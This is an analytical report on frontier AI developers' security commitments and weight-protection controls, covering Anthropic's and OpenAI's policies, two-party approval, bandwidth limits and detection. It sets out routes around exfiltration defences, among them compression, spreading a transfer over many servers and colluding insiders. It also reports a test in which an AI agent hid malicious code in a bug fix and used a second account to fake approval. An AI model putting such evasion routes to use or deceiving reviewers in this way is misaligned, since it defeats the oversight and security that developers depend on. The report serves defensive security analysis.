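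Anthropic had planned to complete the first phase of two ambitious security research projects by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on general hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. In October it announced in its log that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project on extreme security practices. In the same entry, it said the team had concentrated on prototypes and had not focused on matching physical security controls. The log lets readers see the delay and the missing part, but Anthropic itself decided that the result counted as success.

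Anthropic's largest remaining security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across its systems by 1 July 2027. This wording lets the company decide which improvements can wait. The Roadmap also says that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but it doesn't include these improvements in what Anthropic expects to have finished by then. The models may therefore reach that capability months before the company's main defensive work is complete.

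Under the original if-then design, such a gap would have been a reason to stop. The current policy would require Anthropic to discuss the gap in a Risk Report, and Anthropic could choose to delay. In November 2026, it chose to postpone training its next model, although no clause appears to have required this.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

The policy's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

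If Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it falls behind its competitors on safety. This applies when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have such models, or will soon, can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must then wait until, as far as it can judge, its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs.

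Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from automating AI research, and one rival is careless about its safeguards or has published almost nothing about them. Anthropic would have no clear lead, so the first promise would not apply. It would also lack strong evidence that every competitor is safe, so the second would not apply either, even if the other rival's safeguards were strong.

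The evidence is particularly hard to obtain for security because developers keep the details of their defences confidential, partly to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival has reached SL4, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. In April 2026 it added a reminder that it may pause in other circumstances too, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

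If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high but goes ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, the policy requires its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Anthropic must therefore make its argument in public, but it can still go ahead on that basis.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

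OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

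OpenAI requires the same High security controls in all three areas it tracks, and they apply while the model is still in development. Safeguards against misuse aren't required until just before external release. This order makes sense because someone could steal the weights before release.

OpenAI's framework rates a model High in AI self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The High security controls are the only safeguard the framework lists for this threshold, so the security team is responsible for meeting the entire requirement.

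The appendix groups the High controls under six headings:

- **Threat modelling:** regularly updated accounts of how outsiders and insiders might attack.
- **Defence in depth:** separate network segments, isolated workloads, encryption and physical security.
- **Access management:** least privilege, managed devices, multifactor login and regular reviews of who has access.
- **Development and supply chain:** code analysis, checks on suppliers, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure.
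- **Operations:** staff on call around the clock, prompt repair of known flaws, and red teaming.
- **Auditing:** regular checks by outside auditors, with a public summary of findings and key measurements.

These are sensible controls, but many of them correspond to RAND's SL1 and SL2, and two companies could both follow the list and still differ by a full RAND level. OpenAI says only that it "may" require a second person to approve access to models, which is one of the main measures at SL3. The list does not single out model weights or limit outgoing data.

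AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argued that it is impossible to assess a level of security from such principles. It approved of their direction but said they lacked very ambitious measures and, above all, accountability. The audits partly address this criticism. An auditor checking a company against general standards can confirm, for instance, that access reviews take place, but not that the defences would stop a particular class of attacker, because OpenAI has not named one.

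The framework is much stricter about Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The clause appears with almost identical wording in all three areas. It guards against a model becoming extremely dangerous before anyone has worked out how to secure it. The clause doesn't specify how detailed the standard must be or whether OpenAI must publish it, so a company under pressure could satisfy the requirement with a short internal document.

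OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced this change, the company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and establish that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

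OpenAI and Anthropic thus both allow for competitors' conduct, but they start from opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements apply unless it can show that a rival's conduct justifies an adjustment, so they still bind it when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic must delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or sufficiently safe, so under the same uncertainty it has no duty to delay.

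### A second framework, written for the law

OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law. The document also summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The legal document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It replaces High and Critical with numbered tiers but largely keeps their descriptions. For example, Tier 3 in cyber offence is almost word for word the Critical threshold. The document has no equivalent of the clause on halting development, but it rules out deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

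OpenAI is more concrete about security here than in the Preparedness Framework. It says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access through measures such as multifactor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can reach model parameters through internal interfaces, and the system limits how fast they can query them. The company screens employees and contractors and looks for unusual activity. It runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

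But the document's security section describes the same programme for all covered models, whether they are in Tier 1 or Tier 3. OpenAI's security team therefore has one document that lists controls on weights but does not strengthen them as models improve, and another that requires more at each threshold but lists few such controls. Neither describes the security that a Critical model needs.

### OpenAI's revisions since August 2026

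That omission became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had said in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It set stricter security requirements and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

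Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework so that its safeguards cover training as well as deployment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* called the revision a rewrite of OpenAI's core security document.

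Without waiting for the new text, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its own clause depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. In its favour, OpenAI wrote stronger requirements within days of the warning and stopped the work that failed them, even though it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. On a stricter reading, "halt further development" means stopping all development until a standard exists, and the framework is the natural place for that standard. OpenAI stopped only part of the work and described its requirements in blog posts. The text permits either reading, but OpenAI clearly did not meet the expectation of an update before the first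 Critical model.

A further piece of the new approach appeared on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results). The documentation would be based on the safety cases used in other safety-critical industries, which argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called the full version an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

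OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before external release. This significantly extends the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which placed most of its decision points before deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by that date, so its most recent practice is stricter than its formal policy. That is better than practice falling short of policy, but a company can change its practice with less public notice than its policy.

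### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to RAND's scale more directly than OpenAI does. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 security for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends about SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Google has presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does little for society if others do not match it. Anthropic adopted much the same position in 2026.

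The other large developers' 2025 policies said less about how strong their security should be. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models. Meta said that if a model reached its critical threshold, it would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft set stricter security requirements for models with higher risk ratings. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crossed one of its thresholds unless it had appropriate safeguards. Companies often change these policies, so these versions may no longer be current.

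### Did public goals replace binding promises?

The main criticism of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is that it replaced binding promises with public goals. Under version 2.2, missing safeguards were a reason not to train or deploy a dangerous model, but for most of them the company now only has to give an explanation.

The critics can cite Anthropic's own post on the rewrite, in which the company credits the old policy with making it develop stronger safeguards and says that it introduced ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. The old policy could do this because it made the safeguards a condition for releasing models. The Roadmap is meant to preserve the pressure without that condition. In its first months, Anthropic finished one item early and postponed a security project.

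Anthropic replies that society's risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that governments would by now be helping with safeguards too difficult for one company, but they have moved slowly. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the levels.

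How well the reply works for security depends on what a thief would gain. If several developers have models that can help a novice make a known weapon, a terrorist needs to steal only the least protected one, and extra security at Anthropic achieves little on its own. If Anthropic has the most capable model, a thief gets something available nowhere else, so Anthropic's own defences matter a great deal. The thresholds for novel weapons and automated research concern models of this kind. Appendix A accounts for this only where Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead.

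The reply also addresses only a promise to stop, but a binding promise could cover other things. Anthropic could commit to reaching SL4 by a certain date, or before a certain capability, without promising to halt if its rivals pull ahead. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was not possible to show how hard the higher levels are, but Anthropic's own recommendation is roughly SL4. RAND considered some SL4 measures unready in 2024, so Anthropic would run a real risk of missing a firm date. That risk is a reason to choose the date carefully, but it does not explain why Anthropic sets itself no security level between ASL-3 and the level it recommends to everyone else.

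The critics may overstate how firmly the old promises held. Anthropic could always amend its policy with its board's approval, and it narrowed the ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it. A promise the company would have rewritten once it became burdensome was weaker than its wording suggested. Still, the May 2025 change drew public criticism because people could compare the new sentence with the old one. Moving a date on a roadmap that is expected to change will probably attract less attention.

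Events in 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI paused work under a policy with a halt clause, and Anthropic delayed a training run under a policy that no longer committed it to pausing, so a policy's wording does not by itself determine whether a company interrupts its work. Both interruptions were fairly short, and they show that a leading developer can accept a delay of weeks for the sake of security. Anthropic's argument is mostly about a longer stop, perhaps of a year or more while it builds SL4 defences, and no developer has tried that.

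The criticism is therefore right about the higher security levels. Anthropic's reply is a good reason not to promise an open-ended halt regardless of what others do, but it is a much weaker reason to have no binding security target of its own above ASL-3.

OpenAI has since moved towards the same diagnosis. It says that its pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose common standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set capability limit, so cautious developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them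 partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

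## How are access to the weights and routes out of the network controlled?

Most scaling policies name their security controls without explaining how they work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released alongside Claude Opus 4, describes in more detail some of the more than 100 controls the company added for ASL-3 and the attacks they are meant to stop.

Anthropic assumed that attackers would first get in through an employee's laptop or phone, a supplier's software, an office, or a cloud system exposed to the internet. They would then expand their limited access until they could reach the weights (privilege escalation), and finally copy the weights out. Defenders have a chance to stop the theft at each stage.

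| Stage | What the intruder tries | Anthropic's controls | OpenAI's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee device | Malware, stolen passwords, a stolen laptop | Allowlisting, hardware keys, approved devices only | Managed devices, multifactor login |
| Internal network | Moving from an ordinary account to a privileged one | Separate network segments, least privilege, hourly logins for privileged accounts | Separate network segments, least privilege, regular access reviews |
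| Build system | Getting hostile code into the company's own software | Code review, signed changes and builds, package checks | Code analysis, supplier checks, several approvals for changes to critical infrastructure |
| Weight storage | Reading or copying the file | Two-party authorisation, encryption, restricted storage locations | Approval by several people, encryption, continuous monitoring |
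| Exit | Sending the file out | Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Rate-limited internal interfaces, sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default |

The last column combines OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the list in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI calls that list non-exhaustive, so the company may also use other controls.

### From an employee's laptop into the network

Binary allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs. (A binary is a program in the form that a computer executes.) Before a program starts, the computer checks its maker's digital signature, or a short code calculated from the program's contents, against a list of approved software. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the malware won't start, even if it is too new to be caught by ordinary antivirus software, which blocks only programs it recognises as harmful.

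Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, combined with software that watches devices for suspicious behaviour, blocks less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker can avoid introducing a new program by exploiting a flaw in an approved web browser, or by giving hostile instructions to an approved tool such as the Python interpreter, which runs any script it receives. Engineers need such tools because they write and run new code all day, and a central list cannot include scripts they have only just written.

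Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, according to the Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026. This rule is aimed at break-ins like the one at LastPass, where the intruders started with an employee's personal computer. That computer also had outdated software. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic intended to restrict access for any device that had missed critical updates until someone installed them.

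Employees log in with a hardware security key, a device that proves its owner's identity by answering a mathematical challenge. The key is tied to the real website's address, so if an employee follows a link to a convincing fake login page, the key produces no answer that the attacker could use on the real site.

The key protects the login itself. Afterwards, the computer holds a session token, a temporary pass that keeps the employee logged in, and malware may be able to copy it. Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, so a stolen token soon expires. Its systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, so an attacker cannot simply use the token on his own computer. Neither measure stops an attacker who controls the employee's laptop remotely and sends requests through it, because those requests come from an approved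 device and network location.

An attacker with an employee's permissions may still be unable to reach the weights. Segmentation divides the network into zones and blocks connections between zones unless there is a reason to allow them. A recruiter's laptop, for example, has no reason to contact a training cluster. Least privilege limits each account to the permissions its user needs. These controls work to the extent that employees need different access, so the laptop of an engineer who maintains the training systems is a much better target than the recruiter's.

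Compartmentalisation applies this principle to information. Anthropic's 2024 plans included several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, and they covered training techniques and settings as well as weights. Even the older ASL-2 standard required limits on copies of the weights and allowed storage only on approved, restricted systems.

### Code and the systems that build it

The servers that answer customers' questions load the weights without a person approving each request, so an intruder who can change the software on those servers doesn't need to request access. He could also alter the system that enforces approvals. The security of the weights therefore depends on who can change the company's code.

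Anthropic tightened its rules for code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Every change also needs a cryptographic signature, which the engineer's computer calculates from the change and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if an attacker alters the change afterwards or submits one in the engineer's name without her key.

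After source code is reviewed, a build system translates it and combines it with other components to produce the program that runs. An attacker who controls this step can add something that no reviewer saw. Anthropic uses SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, to prevent this. Under such a framework, the build system produces a signed record, called provenance, that identifies the source code and the build process and includes a fingerprint of the finished program. Before running the program, a server can check that the record is genuine and that the fingerprint matches. This blocks an attacker who swaps the finished program for another or builds one from unreviewed code.

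A signed program can still be harmful. The build system will compile and sign code even if a reviewer has missed a hidden flaw or the company has included a corrupted component from outside. Anthropic scans third-party components and verifies packages, and in 2024 it also planned to inventory all the software it uses. An inventory lets security staff quickly find every affected machine when someone reports a flaw in a widely used component.

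A second approval also doesn't help if the same attacker supplies it. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this in July 2026 while testing AI models with internet access and reduced safeguards. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an AI agent proposed a genuine bug fix to an open-source project with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. This is easier in public projects, which accept contributions from strangers, than inside a company, where each account belongs to an employee with a hardware key. But developers build their software from many such projects, so the attack can reach them through a component they trust.

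Under its 2024 plans, Anthropic also manages new production infrastructure as code. Engineers describe every new server, network connection and permission in text files, and a tool creates the real systems from those files. The security team reviews infrastructure changes before they take effect. Without these controls, an administrator could open a route out of the protected network with a few clicks, and nobody might notice for months. The files also let security staff see who proposed a route and why, and compare the real settings with the approved ones. The tool needs strong protection, because an attacker who controls it can rebuild the network.

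Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had extended signing to all internal token traffic and had a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. This addresses tampering, because if an attacker secretly replaced a model after training, the replacement's outputs would fail the check. So far, the signing has caught one rare and harmless fault.

### One request for access to the weights

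Two-party authorisation is the best-known control on the weights. Anthropic's 2025 description and 2024 plans together suggest the following sequence for an engineer who has to repair a damaged copy of a model's weights and cannot do so with her usual tools.

1. She confirms her identity with her hardware key. A thief who has only her password gets no further.
2. She writes down why she needs access. An attacker can lie here, so the justification blocks little on its own, but the approver can check it, and investigators can later compare it with what she did.
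3. A second person authorises the request. An intruder who controls one account now has to control or deceive someone else as well. Because the approval takes place at the time of the request, he cannot use one that somebody gave months ago for another purpose.
4. The system grants the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. If someone has taken over her session, he might be able to read one model's file but not the others.
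5. The system records the request, the approval and what she does with the access. The record stops nothing by itself, but very few people have access at any moment, so security staff have much less activity to watch.
6. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over her account a week later finds that it cannot reach the weights, and nobody had to remember to remove her access.

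This approval step protects well against an outsider who has taken over a single account. It is weaker against a request that needs close scrutiny, because most requests are honest and approvers may start to approve them out of habit. Anthropic has seen this with its coding tool. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, employees who review the tool's commands are a weak defence even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because they almost never find anything malicious. The people who approve weight access may be more careful, since they see fewer requests and know that more is at stake. Anthropic redacted part of its description of the control, and the public text doesn't explain how approvers check a justification.

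Two employees working together can defeat the approval requirement. One makes a plausible request and the other approves it, both using their own keys, so the log shows nothing irregular. They then have valid access to the weights for a limited time.

Two employees who work together to copy the weights still need somewhere to put them. Anthropic's cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area, and the bandwidth limits slow any transfer over the network. The log also records both names, which should deter people who expect to stay in the country. But if one of the two maintains the cloud settings or the bandwidth limits, they may be able to weaken those too.

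A company can make collusion harder by letting fewer people request and approve access. If 50 employees can request access and any of them can approve a colleague's request, 1,225 different pairs could collude (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With ten employees, only 45 pairs could. Choosing approvers from a different team also helps, because the requester is less likely to know them well.

Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 security would stop such a pair, since the standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

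OpenAI doesn't describe the steps of its approval process for unreleased weights, so outsiders can't tell whether an approval lasts an hour or a year. That duration greatly affects what an attacker can do with a stolen account.

Both companies encrypt stored weights. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key but does not help against someone whose approved access includes decryption. Copies stored on cloud partners' computers need the same protection. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, logical separation from other customers, protection against insiders, and approval before anyone gains access to a model deployment. Its threat model includes attacks on cloud providers as a form of supply chain attack. An intruder who comes in through a provider bypasses the AI developer's laptops and internal network and starts much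 closer to the weights.

### Research without direct access to the file

Letting researchers work without access to the weights is safer than granting them access. Most researchers want to know how a model behaves or how its behaviour changes after further training, and they can find out without holding a copy. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would give researchers robust, easy-to-use tools that do not provide direct access to the weights.

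A researcher uses such a tool to send the model a set of questions or to run an experiment on its internal activity. The tool does this work in the protected environment and returns only the results. The researcher's own account never has permission to read the weights file, so neither a disloyal researcher nor a hacker who has taken over her laptop can copy it directly.

An attacker might also use the results of many carefully chosen queries to reconstruct parts of a model or train another to imitate it. OpenAI slows this by limiting the rate of internal queries, and it regularly reviews who has access. A tool that runs only a fixed set of experiments is easier to protect than one that accepts arbitrary code, but frontier researchers often want to run experiments outside that set.

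An incident in April 2026 shows the advantage of letting people use models through an interface without giving them the weights. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights. Anthropic could end the contractors' access by cancelling the key, but that would not have stopped them from using a copy of the weights.

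### How long does it take to copy a model?

An intruder who gets past every earlier control still has to move the weights out of the network. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth so that a file as large as the weights takes longer to steal. It considers these limits the most unusual and experimental of its main ASL-3 controls.

The calculation is simple. Storage sizes are in bytes, network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so

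time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ bits per second.

Copying a hypothetical one-terabyte model would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second (a fast office connection), about 9.3 days at ten megabits per second, and about 93 days at one megabit per second. Anthropic describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte". Three terabytes would take three times as long, or about 278 days at the lowest speed.

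The delay gives defenders time to notice the transfer and cut it off. Suppose they have an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering it each day. The chance that the theft goes unnoticed is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of days the transfer takes. The table shows the results for a one-terabyte file and for a version compressed to a quarter of that size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Chance of going unnoticed | Time for 250 gigabytes | Chance of going unnoticed |
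|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99.5% | 33 minutes | 99.9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 62% | 2.3 days | 89% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.9% | 23 days | 31% |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A tenfold cut in speed makes the theft take ten times as long, and over a long theft the daily risk of discovery compounds until success is very unlikely. If monitoring cannot recognise the transfer, a bandwidth limit only prolongs the theft, so the limit complements detection but cannot replace it.

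Most companies could not use this defence because their valuable secrets, such as passwords, designs or customer records, are small compared with their everyday traffic. Model weights are unusual because they are very large compared with the developer's product, which is mostly text. If a typical answer takes up four kilobytes, a terabyte of weights is the size of 250 million answers. Slowing the transfer also makes the stolen weights less valuable, since the developer may have released a better model by the time a three-month transfer ends.

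Anthropic has not published its actual limits. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and said it hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. In February 2026 it claimed only that the controls make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Neither statement shows whether a theft would take hours or months.

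Setting a limit on outbound data has also improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because the company first had to find out which data leave its systems and why. Security staff who know the normal traffic can recognise a strange connection much more easily, whatever the limit is.

### Ways around the bandwidth limit

**Compression** is the most obvious. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with only a modest loss of ability, and a thief may accept a slightly worse copy. As the table shows, this raises the chance of success at the lowest speed from under 1 per cent to almost a third. But the thief has to do the rounding inside the protected environment, which requires permission to run code there and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

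The limit also has to leave room for **legitimate traffic**, because a company that sells access to its models must send their answers to customers. For example, a server that produced 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would send 0.16 megabits per second. An intruder who took over all of that capacity would need 579 days to copy a one-terabyte file. But a large developer has many servers, and a thousand of them, each sending a different thousandth of the file, could finish in 14 hours. If the intruder used only a tenth of their capacity to avoid attention, the theft would still take less than six days.

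A limit on each machine is therefore not enough. The company also has to track the total data leaving all of them, and preferably check that it looks like the model's answers. Encrypted or disguised data may pass that check, but taking control of a thousand servers is much harder for an intruder than taking control of one.

Developers also have to **move weights between sites**, because a model may finish training in one data centre and then run in many others, some of which belong to different cloud companies. A limit of one megabit per second would slow these transfers as much as it slows a theft, so developers need faster routes. At ten gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer. An attacker who can use such a route gains nothing from compressing the weights, and limits on other routes do little to stop them.

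The developer can restrict the fast routes to known destinations and encrypt the file in transit. This keeps the weights from going straight to an attacker's computer, but a legitimate destination may be less secure than the starting point. Anthropic named this as a growing problem in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the company's attack surface expands as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. Every new site needs its own limits, because a thief could take the weights from any site that lacks them.

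An intruder with administrator access may also be able to raise the limits if they are settings in ordinary network software, which is why changes to security infrastructure need review. RAND reserves output limits built into hardware for SL4. Taking over an administrator's account doesn't let an intruder speed up a physical connection that can carry at most one megabit per second.

Someone could also steal the weights without using the network, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. To prevent this, developers need guards, inspections and encrypted storage, and they depend on whoever owns the building. Anthropic had less reason to worry about its own buildings while it rented most of its computers. In October 2026, it added data-centre security goals to its Roadmap because it is building more data centres itself.

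Finally, an attacker may imitate a model without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they produce a real improvement in a dangerous skill. At an assumed 50 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts come to half a gigabyte, which even a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry in little more than an hour, so the bandwidth limit that protects the weights would not prevent distillation. To make distillation harder, Anthropic shortens and paraphrases some of the reasoning its models show to users, though it says these defences are "not yet highly robust".

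ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stricter customer checks, longer data retention and measures against distillation to make it more expensive to use its models without safeguards, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. A security team may therefore face more determined thieves if these measures work.

### What the controls cost researchers

There is little published evidence on how much these controls slow down engineering. Anthropic says that its stricter code reviews did not do so significantly, partly because Claude helps with them, but it gives no measurements. Claude saves human reviewers time, mainly by checking routine changes to less sensitive files and small updates to already approved changes. This also means that the company relies on a model to help guard the code around its models, which gives an attacker a reason to make a harmful change look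 routine.

The controls also slow down work. Every request for weight access interrupts two people, and a repair at night requires a second person to be available. Someone with a privileged cloud account has to log in about eight times in a working day. A researcher who wants to try a new program on her laptop has to wait until it is on the approved list. Each delay is small, but researchers run many experiments and may face several delays for each one.

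People who can't do their work under a security rule usually ask for an exception. Anthropic's list of further work in May 2025 began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and the company also wanted to measure better how quickly staff resolved them. It evidently had exceptions when it activated ASL-3, though it did not publish their number or importance. Even a few exceptions can matter a great deal. If allowlisting covers 95 per cent of laptops and the other 5 per cent belong to the engineers who maintain the training systems, the laptops most useful to an intruder lack the control.

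Public information was not much clearer in August 2026. Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights but, as ai.rud.is points out, redacted caveats on six of them and did not reveal which six. Withholding the caveats is reasonable because a list of gaps would help attackers, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the gaps are trivial.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much stricter controls would slow its work before adopting them. One project in its *Previous goals* (2026) was a small mock research environment for testing how its main work would function under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them, and it planned to put some systems that run its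 models into isolated environments soon. It did not publish how much slower the work had been.

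## How are theft and insider abuse detected and handled?

Approval rules and bandwidth limits give a security team time to notice a theft and stop it. Besides controls that block attacks, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report therefore lists detective controls, which identify an attack in progress, and responsive controls, which contain it and repair the damage. Both matter most against insiders, who already have valid access.

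### From a log entry to an alert

Suppose an engineer normally works on weekdays, but their account starts reading the weight files of an unreleased model at 3:10 a.m. on a Sunday. Several systems record part of what happens.

| System | What it records | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, device, hardware key, time | Whether the engineer's own key started the session |
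| Approvals | Request, reason, approver, expiry | Whether a colleague authorised the access |
| Weight storage | Files read and amount of data | Which model, and how much of it |
| Laptop | Programs running, condition of the device | Whether someone may be controlling it remotely |
| Network | Destinations and traffic | Whether data are leaving |
| Office doors | Badges and times | Whether the engineer is in the building |

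Few of these entries are alarming alone. Engineers often work at night before a release, and the servers that answer customers routinely load weight files. So the security team copies the logs to one place and compares them. This also protects the evidence, since an intruder who takes over a server can delete its logs but not the copies stored elsewhere. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to keep its main security logs in a combined SIEM/SOAR platform. SIEM (security information and event management) software collects records from many systems and searches them together, and SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software carries out set steps when a search finds something. By May 2025, Anthropic reported central logging with automated analysis and alerts, plus systems that check network traffic for signs of intrusion.

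The two main kinds of search are fixed rules and anomaly tests. A fixed rule flags something that should never happen, such as an account reading weight files without a current approval. That rule misses an engineer who got approval under a pretext. An anomaly test compares an account's activity with its past behaviour, and would flag the Sunday session. It may catch the engineer too, but it also flags many honest people.

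Honest activity is so much more common than theft that even a good anomaly test produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 500 accounts have permanent access to the weights, and the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each day and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the year's one real theft. Analysts then get about 1,825 false alarms a year (500 × 0.01 × 365), and about one alert in 2,000 is real. If access is temporary and only five accounts have it on any day, there are about 18 false alarms a year and one alert in 21 is real. This difference shows why Anthropic counts two-party authorisation as an aid to detection as well as a barrier. Real alert volumes can be high. The software that checks Anthropic's AI coding agents flagged around 10,000 items a week in early 2026, and other models had to filter and summarise them before a researcher looked at the results.

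Analysts also cannot find events that no system recorded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so any misuse during those eleven months would have raised no flags.

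Anthropic later had a model search the stored transcripts. Excluding conversations from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate testing, staff read the remaining 62 flagged conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about. The failure affected deployment safeguards, but security logs can stop in the same way, so a security team also needs an alert for any log that stops unexpectedly.

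### Opening, containing and closing a case

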